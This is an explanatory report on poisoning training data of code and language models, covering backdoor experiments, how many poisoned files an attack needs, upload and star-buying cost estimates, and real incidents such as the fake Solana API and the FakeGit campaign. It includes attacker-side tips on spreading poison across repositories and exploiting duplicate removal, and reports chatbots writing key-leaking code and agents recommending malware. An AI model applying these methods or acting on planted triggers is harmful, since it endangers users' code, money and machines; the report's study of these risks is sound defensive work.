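GPT-2 is hundreds of times smaller than many of today's code models. Training a model of current size from scratch costs too much for most researchers, so they usually fine-tune an existing model on poisoned examples or pretrain a small one.

Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *Poison with Style*, fine-tuned the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to respond to a trigger in the layout of code. Many teams use a program called a formatter to give all their files the same spacing and line breaks, and the researchers chose the style of one Python formatter, Yapf, as the trigger. They first taught the model to recognise formatting styles, then trained it on equal numbers of poisoned and clean examples so that it would write insecure code after Yapf-style code and secure code otherwise. The victim types nothing unusual, because the formatter supplies the trigger automatically.

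The next table shows how often a poisoned model added each type of flaw when it completed real programs that performed a relevant task. The researchers trained a separate model for each flaw.

| Flaw | Poisoned model, Yapf style | Poisoned model, unformatted code | Original model, Yapf style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to check input | 90.9% | 5.8% | 3.4% |
| Letting users reach files outside the intended folder | 64.8% | 5.4% | 3.5% |
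| Letting users run commands on the server | 80.9% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| Letting users put scripts into a web page | 95.2% | 9.5% | 0.3% |
| Letting users alter a database query | 35.3% | 1.1% | 4.2% |

This is strong evidence that a large code model can learn to write several kinds of flaw on cue. Tran and colleagues say the low figure for database queries may reflect the safety training Qwen's developers gave the model.

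The attack was easier to notice than the one from 2020, because anyone who compared a poisoned model with the original would see a drop in performance. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, the original model solved 85.4% and the poisoned ones solved between 73.8% and 82.9%. On another set, MBPP, the score fell from 90.5% to between 80.7% and 84.4%. The researchers used the same analysis program, CodeQL, to choose the flawed training examples and to count flaws in the results. The models may therefore have learned the patterns that CodeQL recognises particularly well.

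*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) tests a detector on 117 code models with up to 34 billion parameters. It uses four published attacks, including Schuster's, each of which poisons a small part of the fine-tuning data. Its example of a bait is a function that displays a web page correctly but skips the framework's built-in protection against malicious scripts. The secure and insecure versions are both valid code, and a casual reader would see little difference.

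Poisoned fine-tuning examples come late in training, so little or no clean data follows to weaken their effect. An attacker who poisons a public repository may not have this advantage. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested poisoning without it. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out a user's requests by running commands.

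The poisoned documents taught the agent to download a program from an attacker's web address and run it. In one version of the attack, the trigger was any file path containing a particular company's name. This resembles a targeted attack on code completion, because such paths are most likely to appear on the company's own computers. The trigger worked almost equally well with paths from the poisoned documents (92.2%) and new paths (92.0%), so the model had learned to react to the name rather than specific paths.

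| Model size | Company name in a file path | Rare string of characters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These rates are for the finished agents, and they need careful reading. The researchers gave each agent 32 attempts at every request and counted the attack as successful if the agent produced the harmful command at least once. If every request had the same chance $p$ of success on a single attempt, then

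$$1-(1-p)^{32}=0.927,$$

which gives a $p$ of about 8%. If some requests were more likely to succeed than others, the average would be higher, so 8% is a minimum. Even that rate would be dangerous in an agent that carries out hundreds of tasks.

The poisoned models performed normally on ordinary requests. At 4 billion parameters, they averaged 58.5% on a group of standard tests after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. The poisoned agents never produced the harmful command on one set of ordinary shell tasks, and produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts on another set without the trigger. A check just after pretraining would also have missed most of the problem, because the attack stayed weak until the model learned the format in which agents receive requests.

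Hu and colleagues found that the form of the poisoned documents greatly affected how often the attack succeeded. Some documents imitated a conversation in which an assistant ran the harmful command. Others looked like ordinary technical texts, such as notes on a change to a project, and stated as fact that the command belonged with the trigger. After all the training, the attack succeeded 92.7% of the time in the largest model when the poison was in technical texts, but only 3.2% of the time when it was in imitation conversations. The researchers suggest that clean training overwrites a habit of replying in a certain way more easily than it corrects a false belief.

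Code files may not be the only source of poisoned training data in public repositories. GitHub projects also contain instructions, change notes and discussions, and The Stack v2 included some of this material. A false statement in a project's documentation could plausibly teach a model the same thing as a poisoned code file, although Hu and colleagues worked with general web text and didn't test this on a code corpus.

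Neither of the two 2026 experiments showed that poisoned pretraining data can teach a large model to write varied flaws. Tran's team showed that a large current model can learn to write them, but they altered the model directly. Hu's team showed that poison in the pretraining data can reach a finished agent, but they used small models and a fixed command that the model could memorise. They describe subtle flaws adapted to each program as an open question. Success rates rose with model size in their experiment, and they expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but a trend across three small models does not measure how vulnerable a commercial model is.

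### Do people accept the suggestion?

A poisoned completion tool does no harm if the programmer rejects what it suggests. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 30 professional developers. The researchers fine-tuned CodeGen, a 6.1-billion-parameter model, on flawed code and built it into an ordinary editor. Ten developers had a completion tool that suggested the next piece of code, ten had a generation tool that wrote a whole passage from a description in English, and ten had no AI tool. The researchers did not tell the developers that the tools were poisoned.

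| Flaw | Accepted from the completion tool | Accepted from the generation tool | Made the mistake with no tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 4 of 9 |
| ECB mode | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 1 of 9 |
| Database query that users can alter | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Command that users can alter | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

The ECB results are the clearest sign of harm, because only one developer without a tool chose that mode. The database task shows almost nothing about poisoning, because nine out of ten developers without a tool made the mistake, the same number as with the generation tool.

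Oh and colleagues think the generation tool did more damage than the completion tool because developers used it at the start of a task, so the flaw was in their code from the beginning. Most developers with the completion tool first looked for code online. Today's coding assistants usually write whole functions or files, so they are more like the generation tool.

Knowing about security didn't help much. Twelve participants worked mainly in cybersecurity, four in each group. Three of the four in the generation group and three of the four in the completion group accepted ECB. None of the other six people in the completion group did. These results give no reason to rely on experts to spot the problem, though the numbers are too small to show that experts are worse at it.

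Each group in the study had only ten people, who worked on short exercises for $12 and had no colleague to review their code. Developers may have become more careful, or more trusting, since 2023. But the study is still much better evidence than an assumption that users accept whatever they see.

When a model works as an agent, the surrounding software runs the commands the model writes, unless the user has asked to approve each one. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, a language model judged that 98.5% of the harmful commands triggered by the company's name would have worked as written. A second agent could review the first one's work, but it might miss a well-disguised flaw. Yan and colleagues cite earlier research in which altered versions of insecure code got past detectors based on advanced language models.

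Insecure suggestions are also common without any attack. Oh and colleagues cite a test of GitHub Copilot in which about 40% of 1,689 generated programs were vulnerable. A programmer who finds ECB in a suggestion therefore has little reason to suspect poisoning, because the model may have learned it from the many people who used it by mistake.

### Other goals

Attackers can use poisoned files for purposes other than inserting flaws into other people's programs. The web address in Hu and colleagues' experiment gives lasting control to an attacker, who can change the program there at any time without altering the model. The researchers say their method could in principle work with any fixed text. A malicious software package has a fixed name, so an attacker could probably teach a model to recommend it the same way, but the experiment didn't test this.

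*Malice in Agentland* (2025) describes training examples that could teach an agent to send a user's private data elsewhere when it encounters a trigger. An attacker without direct access to the dataset could still poison it by corrupting the websites or tools that a developer's agent uses while collecting new training examples.

Some attacks make a model misjudge code that the attacker submits to it, so the trigger can be something no ordinary programmer would write, such as an odd function name. Li and colleagues attacked three kinds of small model this way and succeeded in 98.3% of cases on average. A defect-detection model passed a program with an obsolete SSL version after the attacker added a meaningless variable. A model that detects copied code missed a copy after the attacker renamed a function. A repair model replaced one insecure SSL version with another.

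*Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) covers models that describe what a piece of code does. Its poisoned examples pair code containing a trigger with a false description, such as one saying that the function loads data safely. Someone who relied on the description instead of reading the code could approve something harmful.

A saboteur might only want the model to write code that doesn't work. Hussain, Rabin and Alipour (2023), in *TrojanedCM*, built proof-of-concept models that do this. They altered 2–5% of the training examples so that the word "exit" in a request led the model to add a line that ends the program early. Most programmers would find this fault the first time they ran the code. A change that made code slower or less reliable would be harder to notice, and probably harder to teach the model.

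People other than criminals also have reasons to poison a model. A programmer who objects to companies training on their code could add files that make the code less useful for training, or that teach the model a harmless phrase the programmer could later use to recognise it. This would work the same way as the attacks above, so the programmer's examples would still need to outnumber other people's. A single project is unlikely to achieve that for a common piece of code, but it might for a function that hardly anyone else uses.

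## How many poisoned files are needed

An attacker also has to decide how many poisoned files to publish. The number needed might grow in proportion to the training corpus, because clean files dilute the poisoned ones, or it might stay roughly the same however large the corpus is.

Suppose 250 poisoned files are enough to change a model trained on 250,000 files, or 0.1% of the corpus, and the corpus then grows to 25 million files. If the attack requires a fixed share of the corpus, the attacker now needs 25,000 files, so developers make the attack harder just by collecting more data. If it requires a fixed number of files, he still needs only 250, or 0.001% of the corpus. More data then gives no protection and slightly helps the attacker, because a developer who copies more repositories is more likely to copy his.

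### The 250-document study

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of these hypotheses. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and university researchers collaborated on the study. Davies and Gal (2025), who co-wrote the paper, announced it on October 9 in a summary with the same title. Earlier experiments on pretraining, the long first stage of training on a general corpus, had assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model in the new study, that share would have meant about 155,000 poisoned documents.

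The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, the Chinchilla-optimal ratio. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much data and on twice as much. In every setting they tried 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, and they ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens that formed gibberish. The researchers scattered these documents at random through the training data. Anthropic explains that they chose gibberish partly because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas a backdoor that produces insecure code usually needs further training before they can measure it reliably.

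They measured success by perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict. For a text of $T$ tokens,

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\right),$$

where $p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$ is the probability of each token given the ones before it. If every token were a random choice among 50 equally likely options, the perplexity would be 50. The researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of the results. An increase of more than 50 meant visibly damaged text.

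| Model | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents | Approximate increase in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and worked at every size with 250. The threshold for this attack is therefore somewhere between 100 and 250 documents, and it may vary a little from model to model. With 250 documents, the smallest model had the largest poisoned share but the weakest effect, the opposite of what the share hypothesis predicts. With 500, the effect was similar across all four sizes.

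Souly and colleagues got a similar result with a different backdoor. They took a half-trained copy of Pythia-6.9B, an open language model unrelated to Microsoft's Pythia, and taught it to switch from English to German after three Latin-sounding words. Across poisoned shares from 0.1% to 5%, models that had seen the same number of poisoned samples switched languages about equally often.

This is strong evidence for the number hypothesis, but only for simple behaviour and a trigger that rarely occurs in clean text. A useful attack on a code model is harder than one that produces gibberish, because the model has to write a plausible program with a flaw in the right place. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for backdoors in code or for larger models.

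Thirteen billion parameters is also small by 2026 standards, and developers now train on far more data per parameter. StarCoder2-15B trained on about 270 tokens per parameter, while the models in the study trained on at most 40. The researchers also put the poisoned documents directly into the training data, so 250 of them must reach the model, and an attacker may have to publish many more.

### Fine-tuning

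The same team tested fine-tuning, where datasets are much smaller. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to answer harmful requests that ended with the trigger and refuse the rest. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. They also trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger. It did so more than 80% of the time once the data included 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

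The researchers fitted a formula to the Llama results, in which $n$ is the size of the dataset and $\beta$ the number of poisoned examples:

$$\text{success rate}=0.86\cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}.$$

By this formula, an attacker who wants an 80% success rate needs about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and only about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The researchers warn that many other formulas would fit the same results, so this one shouldn't be extended to datasets of billions of examples.

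### Harmful actions

Hu and colleagues ran the closest test of a harmful behaviour, in which poisoned agents download and run an attacker's program. With about 500,000 poisoned documents and the company-name trigger, the success rate was 92.7% over 32 attempts and averaged 50.9% on a single attempt. The researchers also tried far fewer poisoned documents.

| Poisoned documents | Model size | Trigger | Share of corpus | Success in at least one of 32 attempts |
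|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion (five runs) | both kinds | 0.0003% or less | 0.0% |
| 2,500 | 0.6 and 1.7 billion (three runs) | both kinds | 0.001–0.003% | 0.0–0.1% |
| 2,500 | 4 billion | rare string | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6 billion | rare string | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 50,000 | 1.7 billion | rare string | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 50,000 | 4 billion | rare string | 0.01% | 0.8% |

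So 250 documents were not enough for this attack. The three runs with 50,000 documents don't fit either hypothesis. If the number of poisoned documents decided the result, the runs should have had similar results, and if their share of the corpus did, the smallest model should have been the most affected. But each result comes from one run, and runs vary a lot. When the researchers poisoned 0.1% of the corpus with the rare string, three runs of the largest model ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%.

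This result isn't directly comparable with the gibberish study's, because Hu and colleagues measured their agents after further training on clean data. The number could be higher because the behaviour is harder to instil, because of the later training, or both.

### Common and rare triggers

The number hypothesis is most plausible when clean data contains no examples of the trigger, because even a million more ordinary documents would then add nothing that counteracts the poisoned ones. An attack on ordinary code is different because the clean data also contains the trigger. In the earlier example, the attacker needed 241 files to make ECB the top suggestion. A corpus a hundred times larger, with the same mix of code, would have 27,000 CBC calls and 3,000 ECB calls, so the attacker would need 24,001 files. For a common trigger, simple counting therefore predicts that the attacker needs a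 fixed share of the relevant examples.

An experiment on opinions about companies supports the same conclusion. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) pretrained models to prefer one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. They increased model size from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and scaled the training data in proportion, keeping the poisoned share constant. The amount of poisoned text grew twentyfold, but the bias in the pretrained models stayed roughly the same, particularly at the higher poisoning rates. If only the number of poisoned files mattered, the larger models should have become more biased, unless the effect had already reached its limit. The web contains plenty of clean text about Boeing and Airbus, which could explain why this result differs from the gibberish study.

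Larger models may also learn a backdoor more readily from the same data. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) reports tests of this with Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. After poisoned fine-tuning, the average attack success rate was 78.6% for a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 94.2% for one with 14 billion. This is some evidence that scale doesn't protect a code model, but it doesn't show how many poisoned files an attacker would need in pretraining.

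None of these studies trained code models of several sizes from scratch on a fixed number of poisoned files. Tran and colleagues fine-tuned an already trained model, and Schuster's team ran their 800-file experiment on a single small corpus. It is therefore unknown whether the 250-document rule holds for insecure code. The best guess is that a rare trigger, such as one company's name, needs a roughly fixed number of files, probably well above 250, while a trigger that is common in ordinary code needs more as the corpus grows.

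An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything uses no trigger that would set the poisoned files apart from the rest. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) studies this kind of damage, using gibberish and text that switches language, and measures the poison as a share of tokens. The paper tests how well the model predicts clean text, so its results can't be compared directly with the 250-document figure.

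### What else changes the number

StarCoder2-15B made four and a half passes over its training data, so 56 poisoned files would have appeared about 250 times in total. Those 250 appearances would probably be less effective than 250 different files. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open language model, cites research showing that repeating a document more than a handful of times quickly stops being useful for ordinary training.

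A model adjusts its weights after each batch of samples. Souly and colleagues found that packing more poison into a batch made each poisoned sample less effective, and suggest that the model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the backdoor. When they used batches that were entirely poisoned, the German attack needed about four batches, or roughly 4,100 samples. An attacker might therefore do better with several small repositories than with one large one, especially if the developer groups files by repository, as StarCoder2's developers did. Putting all the poisoned samples in one enormous file could also make the attack less effective.

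In fine-tuning, the effect of poison depended on its position in the data and on the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model. An outsider controls neither. Poison worked best when it was spread evenly through the data. When all of it came first, later clean examples mostly removed the backdoor. When it came last, 100 or more poisoned examples worked if the learning rate stayed constant, but they had little effect if the rate fell towards zero. With evenly spread poison, a sixteenfold reduction in the learning rate raised the number of poisoned examples needed for GPT-3.5 Turbo from 20 to 90.

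*Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (Lee, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can also succeed with fewer poisoned files by choosing carefully which ones to poison. The method compares a model's output on the same code with the trigger and with it neutralised, to find the samples in which the trigger makes the most difference. It beat other selection methods on three code tasks, and its advantage grew as the share of poisoned data fell. The chosen samples also worked on models other than the one used for scoring, so an attacker could use an open model to prepare an attack on a closed one.

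Adding clean data can make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the model instructed to answer in German. Every prompt included the name Michael, and no list contained a German word. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists whose prompts didn't include the name, the model answered in German 72.0% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael.

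They suggest that the clean lists help the model learn what the German is associated with. If every list comes from the German-speaking copy, nothing in the data links the language to the name, but adding clean lists for contrast makes that link clear. Unrelated clean data didn't have this effect. The number of poisoned examples still mattered. In another test, 600 examples with old-fashioned bird names made a model adopt a nineteenth-century persona 77.3% of the time, while 100 examples in a dataset of the same size did so only 7.7% of the time. These were fine-tuning experiments on indirect traits, so they don't overturn the calculation for ECB, where the clean examples directly contradict the poisoned ones. But a corpus full of secure code could help a model learn that only one company's files should be insecure. Schuster's targeted attacks deliberately included that contrast.

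**Duplicate removal.** An attacker can't reach 250 poisoned files by uploading the same file 250 times, because duplicate removal would discard the extra copies. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a web corpus in which removing exact copies reduced 245 billion pages to 97 billion documents, a loss of 60%. Removing near-copies would also remove most of a set of files that differ by only a line or two. The gibberish documents would probably have survived this step, since each combined a different passage with different random tokens. Developers also differ in which copy they keep. *Olmo 3* describes keeping the copy with the latest crawl date, so an attacker who slightly alters a popular page could replace the original by publishing the altered version later.

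### A worked estimate

To get $N$ poisoned files into training, an attacker has to upload about

$$U=\frac{N}{s_{\text{collected}}\;s_{\text{deduplicated}}\;s_{\text{filtered}}}$$

files, where each $s$ is the share that survives one stage. Graf and colleagues made a calculation like this for comments on web pages. They found comment sections on 3.4% of pages, estimated that 71.9% of planted comments would survive text extraction, and found that 5.5% of those would pass the filters. Multiplied together, these give 0.13%, so an attacker trying pages at random would need about 190,000 attempts to place 250 comments.

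That figure overstates how hard the attack is, because most of the attempts are on pages with nowhere to comment. An attacker who skipped those pages would have to post only about 6,300 comments. But the calculation assumes that the crawler visits every page. The planted comments also averaged 37.5 words, far shorter than the documents in the gibberish study, and nobody has shown that 250 such comments would be enough.

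No one has measured the same chain for a poisoned repository, so all the survival rates in the next table are assumptions. The favourable case assumes original files and a corpus with no popularity filter, and the unfavourable case assumes near-copies in repositories that need bought stars to pass one. Filters may remove few of the files in either case, just as The Stack v2's filters removed few Python files. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) even found that one widely used set of quality rules accepted poisoned TrojanPuzzle documents more often than the clean versions, because the added text made short documents longer.

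| | Favourable | Middle | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected (assumed) | 90% | 50% | 5% |
| Kept after duplicate removal (assumed) | 90% | 60% | 30% |
| Passes the filters (assumed) | 95% | 80% | 50% |
| Survives all three stages | 77% | 24% | 0.75% |
| Uploads needed for 250 files | 325 | 1,040 | 33,000 |
| Uploads needed for 800 files | 1,040 | 3,300 | 107,000 |
| Uploads needed for 50,000 files | 65,000 | 208,000 | 6.7 million |

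These are averages, and an attacker would want a margin because a developer usually collects a whole repository or none of it. In the middle case, with 100 poisoned files in each repository, about 48 files from each collected repository reach training, so the developer must collect at least six for the attack to succeed. If each repository has an independent 50% chance of being collected, the attack succeeds half the time with 11 repositories and 98% of the time with 20. If each repository needed 50 stars, the stars for all 20 would cost $120 at the lowest advertised price.

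If insecure code needs 50,000 files instead, the same calculation gives about 2,100 repositories and $12,500 worth of stars, before any margin. A criminal group could still afford that, and the operators of the game-cheat campaign created repositories on a similar scale. But thousands of repositories that all make the same unusual security choice would be much easier to find than 20.

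## Planted repositories found in the world

In the experiments above, researchers put the poisoned files into the training data themselves, so they knew the model had trained on them. Outside the laboratory, an investigator usually has a suspicious repository or a bad answer from a chatbot, and has to work out whether one led to the other. A complete case of data poisoning needs a "yes" to four questions:

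1. Did someone publish malicious or faulty material?
2. Did a developer collect it for training?
3. Did a model learn from it?
4. Did anyone act on the model's output?

It is easy to prove that someone published a planted repository, because the repository is on GitHub and victims sometimes describe what happened to them. Companies rarely disclose their training data, so outsiders usually can't confirm that a company collected the repository or that a model learned from it. News reports often assume that both happened.

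| Case | Published | Collected for training | Learned | Acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Solana trading service, 2024 | yes | presumed | unlikely in the best-known incident | yes, with a $2,500 loss |
| Scam addresses in generated code, 2025 | yes, mostly to fool people | inferred from output | inferred from output | not tested |
| Poison Fountain, a protest project, 2026 | yes | not shown | not shown | not shown |
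| FakeGit, a malware campaign, 2026 | yes | not shown, and not needed | not shown, and not needed | many downloads, but unclear how many came through AI |

### The fake Solana service

In November 2024, a cryptocurrency trader asked ChatGPT for a program to buy tokens on Solana, a blockchain. *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2025) describes the conversation, which the trader made public. ChatGPT first wrote a script for another blockchain, then a harmless general one for Solana. When the trader asked for one that bought from Pump.fun, a popular trading platform, ChatGPT wrote code that sent his wallet's private key to a fraudulent API (a service that other programs use over the internet). The key gives complete control of the money in the wallet. The trader spent several rounds fixing errors with ChatGPT before the script ran. Within 30 minutes, someone had emptied the wallet of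 about $2,500.

Pump.fun had no official trading API, and the fake API's documentation used nearly the same words as the trader's request. Chen and colleagues think this is why ChatGPT chose the fake API. Legitimate services existed but took more work to use, because users sign each transaction on their own computers and never send anyone their private keys.

The scammers had advertised the API on GitHub, Stack Exchange, Medium and Postman, a site for sharing APIs. Rashid (2025) reports in *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* that the security company Netcraft found dozens of GitHub repositories promoting the API. Several fake accounts, with biographies, photos and coding histories, shared a trading program called Moonshot-Volume-Bot with the API hidden inside. At least five people copied the malicious code into their own public projects, some of which showed signs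 of being written with AI coding tools.

The scammers published the code and people used it, but the evidence that ChatGPT learned it in training is much weaker. According to an editor's note in CryptoSlate's *Blockchain security firm warns of AI code poisoning risk*, the trader's screenshot shows a list of sources, which suggests that ChatGPT had searched the web. The article also says that the scammers had registered the API's domain only two months before. Chen and colleagues list October 2023 as the training cut-off for GPT-4o, so if the trader was using that model, its main training data ended almost a year before the domain existed. OpenAI could have added newer material in later fine-tuning, but a web search is a simpler explanation.

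Chen and colleagues nevertheless use the incident to illustrate the danger of malicious training data, although their own study excludes content from search engines. Rashid goes further, saying that the scammers designed their accounts for AI training pipelines and that the victims' copies are now feeding back into training. He doesn't show that any developer collected the accounts or the copies. Convincing profiles and tutorials also fool human programmers, so they aren't good evidence that the scammers were targeting AI training. SC Media, a security news site, describes the same research more carefully, saying the campaign was designed to poison the "training data or search functions" of coding assistants.

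The trader reported the repository to GitHub, which quickly removed it, according to heise online's *ChatGPT*. A newer model could still have learned the API from the material that stayed online, and in August 2025 Chen and colleagues found the service still running at an almost identical address. The Stack v3 would be a good place to look for the campaign's code, since its crawl ended that month and anyone can search its files. A match would prove that the corpus had collected the code, but not that a model had learned to suggest it.

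### Malicious addresses in generated code

Chen and colleagues tested how often models write code containing malicious addresses when they can't search the web. They found 28,570 pages that were still readable from two public lists of scam sites. Language models turned the text of each page into short programming requests that might lead another model to include the site's address in its code. The researchers gave about 265,000 of these requests to four models from 2024 and counted a program as malicious if any of three security services flagged an address in it.

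On average, 4.24% of the programs were malicious, ranging from 3.19% to 5.94% depending on which model wrote the requests and which wrote the code. The researchers then built a harder test from the requests that had produced malicious code in all four models, about 1.2% of the total. They kept 1,377 of these after checking by hand that they were ordinary programming tasks, and tried them on seven models from 2025.

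| Model | Malicious when the request named a scam site | Malicious when it didn't | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.2% | 13.8% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 20.6% | 22.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 29.8% | 35.7% | 34.3% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 42.4% | 43.7% | 43.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.1% | 45.2% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 41.5% | 47.0% | 45.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 42.7% | 48.8% | 47.3% |

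These percentages don't measure how likely a programmer is to get a malicious address in everyday work. The researchers call the harder test a stress test for this reason, and even the 4.24% comes from requests based on scam pages. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored low partly because it refused 40% of the requests. Of the programs it completed, 22.3% were malicious, close to GPT-5's 24.7%.

Of the 1,377 requests, 342 named a scam site, so a model that repeated the address may not have learned it in training. Copying can't explain the results on the other 1,035 requests, where most of the models did slightly worse.

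The models may have guessed some of the addresses. Rashid reports that Netcraft, in a separate experiment, asked models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 well-known brands. The answers contained 97 domains, of which 64 belonged to the right brand, 5 belonged to other businesses and 28 were unregistered or inactive. If a scammer registered one of those 28, the model would send people to a scam without having trained on a malicious page. A request in Chen and colleagues' test could probably still name a service without giving its address, which would make guessing easier.

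Chen and colleagues argue that the models learned the addresses because their developers had all collected the same public scam pages. Their main evidence is that all four original models produced the same 2,029 malicious domains. This explanation is plausible, but the four models received the same requests, some of which included the domain, so many domains would have appeared in all four outputs anyway.

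Developers copy so much of the web that they probably collected some of these scam pages. That isn't evidence that anyone planted the pages to change a model, since most scam sites exist to attract human visitors. The study also covered websites in general, not just GitHub repositories.

It can be hard to trace even a single odd answer from a model to its source. The security company TrendAI investigated a package name that ChatGPT had produced, "ts-migrate-parser", and found it in a text file that a GitHub user had changed in June 2023. The company says OpenAI may have trained on that file, but the name could also have come from a private package with public documentation. TrendAI could not tell which without access to the training data.

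### FakeGit and live search

The FakeGit malware campaign reached AI users without relying on model training. *AgentBaiting* (2026), a report by the browser security company Island, describes about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories. More than 800 of them were disguised as MCP servers or skills (packages of instructions and tools that add abilities to an AI agent). Their download links led to SmartLoader, a program that installs other malware, such as a password stealer. The Hacker News (2026) described the campaign as still under way in July.

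The operators copied real projects and the profiles of real developers. Help Net Security's *AI agents tricked into recommending malicious GitHub repositories* describes one repository with 63 stars and 18 forks that imitated a project with over 67,000 stars. Its star count would have met PolyCoder's minimum of 50 but not Seed-Coder's minimum of 100. The operators also got more than 600 listings in public directories of AI tools, some of which automatically reproduced the malicious download link.

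Island's researchers then asked AI agents to find tools, without giving them any links. When asked for a free MCP server for the retailer Walmart, Gemini and ChatGPT both recommended the same malicious repository as their first choice. In another test, Claude Code recommended a legitimate skill for writing film-style prompts, but also gave the installation steps for a malicious one, which included clicking past a Windows security warning. In other runs, it examined the malicious repository more closely and refused to recommend it.

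This is retrieval, in which the software around a model finds a page while answering a request and adds its text to what the model reads. The model's weights don't change. An attacker who relies on retrieval needs only one convincing repository that a search will find, so calculations about 250 or 50,000 poisoned files don't apply. Removing the repository and any copies ends the problem, whereas a model trained on it could keep recommending it after the page was gone.

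Investigators have several ways to tell the two apart:

- **Dates.** If the material appeared after the model's last training, the model can't have learned it. Material older than that could have reached the answer either way.
- **Search records.** A list of sources or a log of the agent's searches shows what it read. A source that contains the malicious address is a likely origin, though the model might have known the address already.
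- **A repeat without search.** If the bad answer disappears when the investigator turns search off, it probably came from retrieval. If it stays, the model either learned the address or guessed it. One attempt isn't enough, because models vary their answers.
- **The corpus.** For a model with public training data, anyone can look for the file. The strongest test would be to train the model again without it, but for a large model only the developer could realistically do that.

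Dates are often enough to distinguish retrieval from training-data poisoning. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who published a false article saying that he was a champion hot-dog eater. Leading chatbots repeated the claim less than 24 hours later. Despite the title, this was almost certainly retrieval, because developers don't train and release new models that quickly. Retrieval probably also explains what happened with a hoax described in AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Reddit users made up a story that Donald Trump had died of rabies on June 7, 2026, and for a while DuckDuckGo's AI search summary repeated it as fact. By August the error seemed to be gone.

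FakeGit reached people, but it isn't clear how many came through an AI agent. Files in about 200 of its repositories had more than 14 million downloads by July 2026. Techzine's *Fake GitHub projects lure AI agents into malware* notes that not all of these led to infections, and some may have been faked. The recommendations above come from Island's tests rather than from victims.

A developer could also collect FakeGit's repositories as training data, but they would make poor material. The Stack v2's rules, for example, would exclude the malicious archives and, for any code copied from a project with 67,000 stars, would usually keep the original instead of the copy. The descriptions could remain as documentation and might teach a model to recommend the fake tools, but nobody has shown that this happened.

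### Poison Fountain

Some people openly want to damage AI models. Poison Fountain, a project that began in January 2026, supplies website owners with faulty code to feed to AI companies' crawlers. Futurism, a technology news site, says the project aims to sabotage models that train on this code. Futurism also repeats a claim, made by a source to the news site The Register, that the project's members work for major American AI companies.

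At least one programmer has made the material easier for website owners to spread, by writing *Discourse Poison Fountain*, an add-on for the forum software Discourse. The add-on puts hidden links to the poisoned content on every page shown to logged-out visitors. By default, it also tells crawlers not to follow those links, so a crawler that obeys the site's rules should never collect the faulty code. The add-on's existence doesn't establish how many website owners distribute the material.

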